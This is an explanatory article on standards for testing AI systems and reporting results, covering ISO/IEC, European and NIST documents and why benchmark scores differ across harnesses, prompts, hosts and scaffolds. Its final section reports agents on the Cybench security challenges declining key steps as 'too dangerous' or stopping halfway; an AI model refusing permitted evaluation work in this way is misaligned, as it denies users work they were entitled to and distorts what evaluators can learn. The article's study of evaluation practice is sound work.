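# Technical Standards for Testing AI Systems and Reporting the Results

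## What is a technical standard for AI evaluation, and what is it for?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out terms, methods or requirements for repeated use, so that people who have never met can make, measure or buy things in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The wording appears in Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary. Standards cover screw threads, the strength of structural steel and how laboratories calibrate their scales.

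A standard for AI evaluation may cover how a laboratory runs a test or how it reports the outcome, and occasionally what outcome is good enough. An evaluation means testing a system for a stated purpose, and includes everything from the choice of test to the written result. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says AI standards aim to provide shared terms, norms for governing AI, and measurements that people can compare. Much of the current work on testing concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to text.

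### One test from start to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a language model answers university-level science questions. It picks a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. This one has 400 questions, each with four options. The laboratory runs the test with software called an evaluation harness. For each item, the harness puts the question into a template requesting a single-letter answer, sends the resulting prompt to the model (often over the internet, to a company that runs it) and stores the reply. The scoring rule looks for a letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key, giving one point for a match and zero otherwise. If the model earns 300 points, the laboratory reports 300 out of 400, or 75%.

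Two equally careful and honest laboratories could run the same benchmark on the same model and report different figures. One might word the prompt differently, or let the model reason at greater length before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes many such choices in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Even at temperature zero, replies can vary because of the way a provider processes requests in batches. Two providers may also run the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. And if the model's safeguards lead it to refuse a chemistry question, the evaluators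 have to decide whether the refusal counts as a wrong answer.

Testers can score the same answers differently even when they agree on the answer key. Suppose the laboratory gives the model five trials at every item, and on one item the model is right twice. Averaging over the trials gives that item a score of 0.4. Counting the item as solved if any trial succeeds, a rule testers call pass@5, gives 1. Requiring success in most of the trials gives 0. All three scores are valid. The average measures typical performance, pass@5 measures whether the model can succeed at least once in five trials, and the majority rule is closer to measuring what a user could depend on.

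Requiring every tester to follow the same procedure would not always help. The International Network recommends identical scoring for all the models in a comparison, but it is less strict about prompts and settings. A model's poor result with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. Testers looking for the upper limit of a model's ability therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings until the ability shows, which is called elicitation. Testers who want to know whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another should keep the prompt the same. These two goals need different evaluation protocols, meaning the full set of procedures for a test. A standard can fix some of the choices and require testers to disclose the rest.

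### What a standard can fix

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for NIST, sets out the broad definition of a standard in US law. It includes definitions of terms, test methods, formats for information, performance requirements and management practices. A standard for AI evaluation can therefore specify the vocabulary, the test method, the reporting format, the pass mark, and the management process of the organisation behind the product.

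Unclear vocabulary causes a good deal of trouble. In steelmaking, tensile strength is the greatest force a test bar carried divided by the bar's original cross-sectional area. A mill that used the area after the bar had stretched and thinned would get a higher figure from the same steel. AI testers have not agreed on their basic terms. The International Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing activity as a whole. A contract for "three evaluations" could therefore mean two very different amounts of work.

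A test method is a standard that specifies how to carry out a test. For a tensile test, in which a machine pulls a steel bar until it breaks, the standard specifies the shape of the bar, the rate of pulling and how to record the force. For AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213 specifies ways to assess how well a machine-learning system sorts cases into classes. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists it among the existing assessment procedures.

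A common reporting format lets readers find the same facts in the same place, whoever ran the test. A steel mill's test report, for example, gives the batch, its chemical composition and its measured strength. NIST (2026) has announced that results from its new AI testing programme will list the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. The 75% in the example above, reported on its own, would omit most of these details.

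The pass mark is the requirement that a product must meet. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard for water pipes, which can state the pressure a pipe must withstand and give a test for it. They call this a performance standard, because the maker can choose the material and design. A design standard would instead require copper of a given gauge and diameter, and would rule out a stainless steel pipe even if it withstood the pressure. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave more room for innovation. AI has few pass marks of either kind. India's telecommunications standards body comes close with its 2023 standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, which Agarwal and Nene describe as also covering certification.

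Management standards set requirements for how an organisation works, not for the properties of its products. ISO 9001 covers how a company, such as a pipe factory, manages quality. ISO/IEC 42001 does something similar for organisations that develop or use AI. A certificate of this kind is evidence about a firm's procedures, though a buyer can easily misread it as evidence about the product. A firm could hold one whatever its model scored on the science benchmark.

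Fixing one of the five does not fix the others, and a sound standard can still test the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard meant to ensure electrical safety. If it covers only the cord and ignores the heating element, it will not serve that purpose, however exact its test of the cord.

### Who writes standards

ISO and IEC are consensus bodies whose members are national organisations. Experts from the member countries draft the standards in committees. The two bodies run a joint committee for information technology, and its subcommittee SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. Under the rule printed in an ISO/IEC guide (1994), a draft from the joint committee became an international standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies that voted approved it. Europe's consensus bodies are CENELEC for electrical fields and CEN for most others. The European Commission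 can ask them for a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

This procedure gives many parties a say, and it takes time. Lane expects that AI standards will often come out after the technology is already on the market, particularly for generative AI.

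Government measurement institutes can move faster because they do not need an international vote to publish guidance. NIST is the main example. Its January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on draft voluntary practices for the kind of test described above. According to the notice, consistent practice in the field is only beginning to emerge.

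NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) counts hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems since then, in fields such as speech, translation, face recognition and video search. Its text-retrieval series, TREC, started in 1992 with 25 organisations that tried their algorithms on one shared collection of text, and had served more than 300 organisations by the time of NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*. Despite this experience, NIST doubted in the 2021 document that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric or method for all of AI.

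Most AI benchmarks came about informally. Somebody released a dataset, others found it useful, and after a while reviewers expected to see results on it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces this practice to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting and each tested its program on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. When they tested other researchers' methods on these characters, one method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% scored only 19.6%.

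The gap shows how little a score could mean before there was common data, but it does not show that the new data was the right measure. Highleyman himself called the set an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and offered copies for the cost of reproduction and postage. Laboratories adopted it anyway. Informal standards still spread this way, often well beyond their original purpose. Orr and Kang cite a finding that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from a different domain. Such a benchmark can be very useful, but its wide use does not prove that anyone has checked whether it suits the task.

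### Voluntary and binding use

Standards published by ISO are voluntary unless a law or contract requires people to follow them. In the United States, the Energy Star label for efficient appliances is also voluntary, but the programme relies on independent certification of the products that carry it. For children's products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing, backed by civil and criminal penalties and a recall system.

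Conformity assessment means showing that a product meets requirements, which can come from a standard, a regulation or a contract, as ISO explains. This is separate from whether a standard is binding. Three terms used in conformity assessment are easy to confuse.

Testing determines a characteristic of an object by a specified procedure. For example, a laboratory can test a pipe by raising the pressure in a sample until it bursts and recording that pressure. Someone must still state that the pipe meets the requirement. If the manufacturer does so, the statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps associate these declarations with products whose failure would do little harm, or with markets where penalties and recalls work well. If an independent body reviews the evidence and makes the statement, it is called certification. In accreditation, a body examines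 a laboratory or certifier and formally recognises it as competent to do specified work.

In the science example, the 75% is only a test result. If the developer announced, based on that result, that the model met a published requirement, that would be a supplier's declaration. For a certificate, an independent body would have to confirm that the model met a stated requirement. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" has at most a certificate from another organisation. Accreditation is not compulsory for certifiers, and ISO cautions that one without it is not necessarily disreputable.

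### Where the demand comes from

People who compare models have the most obvious need for standards. If two developers report 75% and 79% on the same benchmark under different protocols, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. In its new programme, NIST tries to remove this doubt by running the models itself on common data that it keeps hidden from their developers.

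Buyers face a related problem when deciding what to purchase. In its January 2026 notice, NIST asked for comments from procurement specialists, among others. Buyers also have to know which measure to ask for. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about not wasting interviews on weak ones. They need different measures, and a single accuracy figure would serve neither well.

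The remaining source of demand for standards is the law. Agarwal and Nene point out that a statute such as the EU's AI Act may require a developer to assess a high-risk system for fairness without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools. They describe a chain from the law to a standard, an assessment procedure, a tool and finally a certificate, with each link narrower and more detailed than the one before. If a link is missing, two companies can both report compliance after carrying out quite different assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires model evaluations to demonstrate qualities including reproducibility and external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. These requirements are reasonable, but a laboratory still needs a method for meeting them.

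It is harder than supporters sometimes imply to establish how far standards meet any of this demand. Lane finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards advances innovation or trust, and adds that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out of a market. The international committees have also put most of their effort into work other than measurement. Lane quotes an earlier NIST plan, which observed that relatively few of SC 42's projects had focused on it.

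## What have standards bodies specified so far, and how binding is it?

Standards bodies have so far written more about how to organise AI testing than about the tests themselves. Most of their documents on language models are still drafts, and nearly all are voluntary. The international subcommittee, SC 42, has made progress since NIST observed that few of its projects dealt with measurement. In July 2026 it had 44 published standards and 48 under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Those under development include a series on testing.

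### The ISO/IEC documents

That series is ISO/IEC 42119. Its Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), is a technical specification, which the two bodies use when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. In 34 pages, it applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on testing any kind of software, to AI. The older series describes test processes at three levels: setting an organisation's general approach to testing, managing a project's tests, and running them. It also has templates for test documents and techniques for designing test cases.

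Under Part 2, testers choose tests based on the system's risks. Suppose a bank is testing a system that scores loan applicants. One risk is that the training data contain too few young applicants, so the bank would choose a test of data quality. Another is that applicants' circumstances change until the patterns the model learned no longer hold, a form of what ISO/IEC call concept drift. A single test before launch would miss that, so the bank would also have to plan tests to run while the system is in use. It would follow the 29119 processes to plan, run and record all these tests. Two of the older documents, on processes and on documentation, are normative references, which means that some or all of their content counts as part of the requirements of Part 2, so a laboratory that buys only Part 2 does not have all the requirements.

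None of this would settle a disagreement between two laboratories about how to word a prompt. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8 describes existing work on testing, verification and validation as high-level guidance for all types of AI systems. It identifies the gap to fill as specific guidance on systems that answer prompts in text.

Part 3 covers verification and validation. In software engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. A hospital's note-taking system might transcribe every word correctly, as specified, but produce notes too long for doctors to read. The methods in Part 3 include simulation, evaluation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a given property. ISO/IEC still had Part 3 in draft in 2026.

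Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025. Its planned scope runs from choosing objectives and lines of attack to reporting the findings, and includes all types of AI system.

Part 8 comes closest to testing chatbots. It will cover systems that take a text prompt and generate text in reply. In the proposal, ISO/IEC say it is needed mainly because the output of such systems is less bounded and less predictable than that of other AI, and because methods for assessing them are fragmented. The document would deal with red teaming, benchmarking and the interpretation of results. It would leave out attacks that do not work through prompts, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

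The proposal also limits Part 8 to a qualitative specification. It would list the concerns a tester has to address but would not give technical quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. This is a serious limit, because two laboratories could address the same concerns and produce evidence of very different strength. Suppose one sends a model 50 randomly chosen prompts, the other sends 5,000, and neither sees a harmful reply. At the usual 95% confidence level, the first result is compatible with a true rate of harmful replies as high as about 6%, and the second with a rate of at most about 0.06%. A suitable number of prompts depends on the system and on how much harm a bad reply would do, which is a reason to leave the number open, but readers of the two reports would need to know how many prompts each laboratory used.

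Two further ISO/IEC documents deal with benchmarks and measures. One is TR 42106, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, a technical report that informs readers and contains no requirements. It examines whether testers could set different reference values for AI systems according to their complexity and use. For example, a company might estimate people's disposable income with a simple formula to choose which advertisements to show them, while a bank might estimate it with a large neural network to decide on housing loans. A wrong estimate matters much more in the second case, so it would make sense to hold the bank's system to stricter values. The report compares how existing frameworks for managing AI handle this, and identifies gaps that would have to be filled before the frameworks could guide testers. Voting on the final draft closed on 16 February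 2026, and ISO then moved it to publication.

The same report uses "benchmark" in a way that AI researchers may not expect. Its drafters found 76 results for the term in ISO's terminology database, reduced them to 14 definitions, and settled on a "reference point against which comparisons can be made". For researchers, the benchmark in the science example is the 400 questions and their scoring rule. Under TR 42106, it could instead be a score of 80% that a buyer wants the model to match. Anyone who uses the word in a contract should state which meaning applies.

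TS 4213, on classification, is older and narrower, and is the most concrete of these documents. TR 42106 refers to it for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For example, a spam filter checks 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam. It flags 80 emails, and 60 of those are spam. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that are spam, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the spam that it caught, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all emails that it classified correctly, is 94%, because it also left 880 genuine emails alone. That is only slightly better than the 90% accuracy of a filter that flagged nothing.

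Fixed definitions of these measures prevent one kind of confusion, but the measures need a known right answer for every case, as in a multiple-choice test. A model's summary of a long contract has no such answer. The July 2026 list from Portail Qualité includes a successor, ISO/IEC 4213, that would add regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar cases) and recommendation. A separate document, ISO/IEC 23282, would cover evaluation methods for systems that process natural language. Both were still under development.

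### How a European standard gains legal effect

European standards are also voluntary, but some can acquire a legal effect that the ISO/IEC documents lack. This takes several steps, and EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, has completed more of them than any other standard written for the AI Act.

The process begins with a request from the European Commission, which sets out the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas:

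- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a product reaches the market
- conformity assessment

JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors but do not write the text.

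When a draft is ready, the committee submits it for enquiry, when national standards bodies review it and send comments. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 is dated October 2025. After revision, the members hold a formal vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In July, Portail Qualité listed it among the published standards.

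A published standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first reviews the text against the AI Act, and cites the standard if it judges that the text reflects the law accurately. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider falls short. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so that providers can see which requirements the presumption covers.

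In June 2026 the catalogue still marked EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized". The Serbian standards institute explains in its entry for another draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025), that the Official Journal does not cite a standard unless the word "harmonized" appears beside the directive. A company could therefore learn a good deal by following EN 18286 at that point, but it could not rely on the presumption of conformity.

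EN 18286 is also a management standard. It covers matters including a strategy for complying with the law, staff competence, control of suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In CEN's October 2025 draft, verification and validation take up about one page out of more than 50. The standard defines quality as compliance with all the requirements of the AI Act that apply to the provider. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, was therefore unsuitable. The European Commission explains that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A firm that already holds a 42001 certificate has done some of the necessary work but not all of it, and an annex to the draft shows which clauses of the two standards correspond.

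### The European drafts on accuracy and other properties

The other European standards are at an earlier stage. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) (prEN 18228) went to enquiry in May 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. CEN sent out the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, on 7 May and the logging draft, prEN 18229-1, on 28 May. The catalogue listed these last two as not harmonised, as expected for drafts.

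Accuracy (how often a system gets things right) and robustness (how well it holds up when conditions change or inputs are faulty) were both once the subject of prEN 18229-2. Accuracy has since moved to Part 4, as CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows, and robustness to Part 5. The ISS entry shows that comments on a Part 2 draft with the old title closed on 6 January 2026, but by July Portail Qualité listed Part 2 under the title "Transparency". The German standards body's record, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has the old title above a summary about transparency. DIN opened its projects for Parts 4 and 5 on 4 August 2026. An article from 2025 that refers to prEN 18229-2 may therefore be about a different subject from the current draft.

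European standards may not specify how to test a model for some time. The finished standard covers a company's procedures. Accuracy and robustness, which deal most directly with what a system can do, only recently became separate projects. Even when complete, these standards may contain few numbers, because the planned one on accuracy is for organisations in every sector, and the same accuracy figure would hardly suit both a medical scanner and a tool that sorts job applications.

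### What the EU Code of Practice requires

All of these standards are for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. General-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, come under different obligations in the AI Act. Those obligations are legally binding, but the code of practice that the European Commission has endorsed to help companies meet them is voluntary. Following the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards provide.

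Appendix 3 of the code's part on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity as well as reproducibility and external validity, according to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). A test has internal validity if its result comes from the model being tested and not from a fault in the set-up. For example, a test lacks internal validity if the model scores low because the software running the test cuts off long replies before they reach an answer. Reproducing the result would not rule out this fault, since another laboratory using the same software might get the same low score.

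External validity can fail even when the other two hold. A model might score well on exam questions in any laboratory with a sound harness and still be of little help to a chemist with a real problem. Most published scores are therefore not enough to meet the code.

### The American drafts

A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI), as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In the titles of NIST documents, "SI" means the same thing as "AI", not a machine that outdoes the best human minds.

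NIST took comments until 31 March on NIST AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, and it includes a glossary. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging. In July the International Network was still citing the January draft. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of test results.

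NIST is also trying to speed up the formal standards process with "zero drafts". It collects views on a topic, writes a thorough draft, takes further comments and then proposes the result to a standards body. NIST warns that the text would probably change again there, because the committee would treat it like any other proposal. One of the two pilot topics is the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. NIST (2025) published an outline for it and asked for comments by September 2025. The planned document is an overall framework to help people design suitable tests, for use alongside the ISO/IEC standards. A year later it was still an outline, and the first full zero draft was on the other topic, public documentation for models and datasets (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026).

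NIST has published a separate draft on designing assessments, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It came out on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. An organisation works through four stages, starting from what it wants to learn about its AI system, and ends up with its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. This consists of Events and Tools, which it uses to test the system. The Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and practical advice.

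The framework covers statistical models, language models, agents and many other types of AI, and is meant to measure a system's effects in real use. A hospital and a bank would build different TEVV-Athlons, and so might two hospitals with different concerns. This flexibility helps an organisation find out whether its own system is working, but two organisations can both follow the framework and produce results that can't be compared. NIST's first request to commenters was for views on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so these basic terms were not yet settled.

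The newest draft is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task compared with what they could do without it, for instance with an internet search. In a simple uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model and a similar group attempts it without. The difference between the groups measures the model's effect, which a benchmark score can't show because the model works alone in a benchmark. NIST announced the draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and comments are open until 22 February 2027. NIST's list of updates gives the full title as *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The draft is part of a new series that also includes a November draft from NIST (2026) on attacks against machine-learning systems, so a search for "NIST AI 800" will no longer find all the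 relevant NIST documents.

None of these documents binds anyone outside the government. CAISI's stated task is to help industry develop voluntary standards and to make voluntary agreements with developers. Government purchasing could make testing practices binding on suppliers if agencies wrote them into contracts. NIST reports that CAISI signed an agreement to support the evaluation of AI during procurement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying.

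### The international network's guide

The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on AI 800-2 and is mainly for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the user. The network's members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and renamed it later when they turned to the science of measurement. The network is a group of governments rather than a standards body, and its guide did not go through the kind of national vote that an ISO standard needs. The guide's authority comes from the network's members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but they have not made it compulsory.

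The guide covers using existing automated tests, from choosing one to running it and finding faults. It does not cover building new tests or interpreting the results. It also leaves out red teaming, uplift studies, assessments that need specialist expertise, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It excludes tests of agents too, although the network thinks much of the advice applies to them. Other bodies' drafts cover some of these subjects, such as Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119 for red teaming and SP 2400-801 for uplift. An evaluator with a broad assignment would have to work from several documents, written by different bodies and at different stages of completion.

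### Status and force of each document

The table gives the latest status on record for each document, with the date where it may since have changed.

| Document | Body | What it fixes | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC | Test processes, test documents, choice of tests by risk | Published November 2025 | Voluntary |
| TS 42119-3, -7 and -8 | ISO/IEC | Verification and validation; red teaming; text-generating systems | Under development, July 2026 | None yet |
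| TR 42106 | ISO/IEC | Nothing binding; surveys ways to grade benchmarks | In publication, March 2026 | None; information only |
| TS 4213 | ISO/IEC | Measures for classification | Published; successor under development | Voluntary |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | A provider's quality management | Published 2026; not cited in the Official Journal in June 2026 | Voluntary; gives presumption of conformity only after citation |
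| prEN 18228, 18282 and 18229-1 | CEN and CENELEC | Risk management; cybersecurity; logging | At enquiry, May 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-4 and -5 | CEN/CENELEC | Accuracy; robustness | German projects opened August 2026 | None yet |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Endorsed by the European Commission | Qualities that model evaluations must demonstrate | In force | Voluntary way to meet binding obligations; no presumption |
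| AI 800-2 | NIST | Practices for automated benchmark evaluations | Draft, January 2026 | Voluntary |
| Zero draft on testing | NIST | Overall framework for designing tests | Outline, August 2026 | None |
| AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | NIST | Method for designing an organisation's own assessment | Draft, August 2026 | Voluntary |
| SP 2400-801 | NIST | Practices for uplift studies | Draft, November 2026 | Voluntary |
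| Guide to automated evaluation | NAAIMES | Practices for third-party evaluators | Issued July 2026 | Voluntary |

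## What must be fixed for two laboratories to run the same test?

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7% and 48.8% on the same questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The lower score appeared on the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and surprised people who had seen a much higher figure in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation harnesses, the software that runs the test and scores the answers.

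The comparison covered three harnesses: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the harness the leaderboard used, which came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Their prompts were nearly alike, but EleutherAI's left out the opening sentence that named the subject in the other two and added the word "Choices" before the options. All three gave the model five solved examples before each question.

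The harnesses differed more in how they turned the model's output into an answer. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of only four tokens, the letters A to D, and took the most probable as the answer. HELM let the model produce a token from its whole vocabulary and gave a point only if it was the right letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer (the letter followed by the option's text) and took the most probable.

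Suppose the right answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 20%, the other letters 5% each, and the word "The" 30%. The Berkeley code would mark the model right, and HELM would mark it wrong if the model produced "The". With EleutherAI's method, the length of the options also affects the result, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the letter A is followed by ten tokens of text and the letter B by two, and each of those tokens has a probability of 70%, then option A comes to about 0.6% and option B to about 2.5%, so the method would record B. An evaluator can correct for length, but the two laboratories would have to agree on whether and how to do so.

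| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B scored much lower on EleutherAI's harness than on the other two, but GPT-NeoX 20B scored higher. EleutherAI's harness also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B. No fixed correction could therefore convert one harness's scores into another's.

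Contributors to EleutherAI's harness soon fixed this discrepancy by rewriting its MMLU code to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face ran the leaderboard again. But similar gaps kept appearing. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU in Google's paper and 65.22% in an outside test. Stanford CRFM complained that developers often published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them, and did not use open harnesses.

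### Running the same harness twice

Agreeing on a harness solves only part of the problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stanford's official HELM records with its own local runs of HELM, matching the results item by item. The 42 comparisons covered three older models on each of 14 benchmarks.

Three of the comparisons were impossible because the two runs had no items in common. All three involved a benchmark in which models judge whether two product listings describe the same product. HELM picks 1,000 pairs of listings at random with a fixed seed, a starting number that should make the selection the same every time. But a newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The items' position numbers still matched, so anyone who had checked only those would have compared answers to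 different questions.

On a reasoning benchmark, one model scored zero in the official records but above zero in the local run. The official run used a hosting company's service, where each of the model's replies began with a line break. HELM's recipe set a line break as the stop signal, so the software cut every reply to nothing and scored the empty text. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. Batzner and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to chance, since the recipe for that test samples the model's answers at random.

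### The layers of a protocol

For two laboratories to run the same test, the evaluation protocol has to specify each layer of it, from the items to the final average. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) lists three principles for doing this from NIST's draft AI 800-2: comparability across models, external validity and cost control. The International Network adopts the same three in its guide. These principles often conflict. A test with realistic tasks and many attempts per item is expensive, while a cheap test under artificial conditions may give results that are easy to compare but of little use to a buyer.

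A protocol must first name the benchmark version and the exact items to be run, because evaluators do not always run all of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix real faults in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI once ran only 477 of them because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

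The prompt template now matters less than it did for LLaMA, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library worded the prompt differently, only two told the model to think step by step, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with a single set-up varied about as much, so the differences may have been due to chance. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its independent results. A 15-point gap like LLaMA's is therefore unlikely for a current model on a multiple-choice test.

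Temperature is one of several sampling settings. Two others, top-p and top-k, restrict the model to its more probable tokens. A protocol should state all three, though a model's answers can still vary when they are fixed.

Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost, and the International Network notes that the effect can be especially large in advanced mathematics. A laboratory can easily get the setting wrong without noticing. In Epoch AI's tests, one hosting company did not receive the setting correctly from the service that passed on the requests, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A laboratory could have requested high effort and reported the result as a high-effort score when the model had not run at that setting.

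The number of attempts has the largest effect when one success is enough. If a model has a 30% chance of solving an item on each try, its chance of at least one success in five tries is 83%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is about 0.2%. Testers call the rule that requires five successes pass^5, which is easy to misread as pass@5, the rule that requires only one.

For agents, Epoch AI found that the biggest difference came from the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in repeated steps. Changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Switching scaffolds can also raise one model's score and lower another's, which can change which model scores higher. Batzner and colleagues report results for two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research by running its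 code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with CORE-Agent, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent.

The budget limits the tokens, time or money an agent may use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the performance of cybersecurity agents rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds roughly the same number of points, so a score reported without its budget is a poor guide to how far the agent could have got. Time limits can also distort a comparison, because a slightly faster agent finishes tasks that a slower one would have solved a few minutes later.

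Laboratories must also fix how they access the model, which many evaluators overlook. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that scores differed between hosts for every open model it tried. Some hosts returned errors when busy, which counted as wrong answers in Epoch's comparison, and others cut replies short. One OpenAI model needed more than 32,000 tokens per reply for GPQA-Diamond, and some hosts did not allow that many. The International Network advises running a few items and comparing the results with published scores before paying for a full run.

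Safeguards can lower a model's score on a task even when the model is able to do it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, ran models on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Such a score is meaningful for a customer, who will get the model with its safeguards on, but it is too low for a government that wants to know what the model could do for a malicious user. The protocol has to state whether the safeguards were on and how refusals count.

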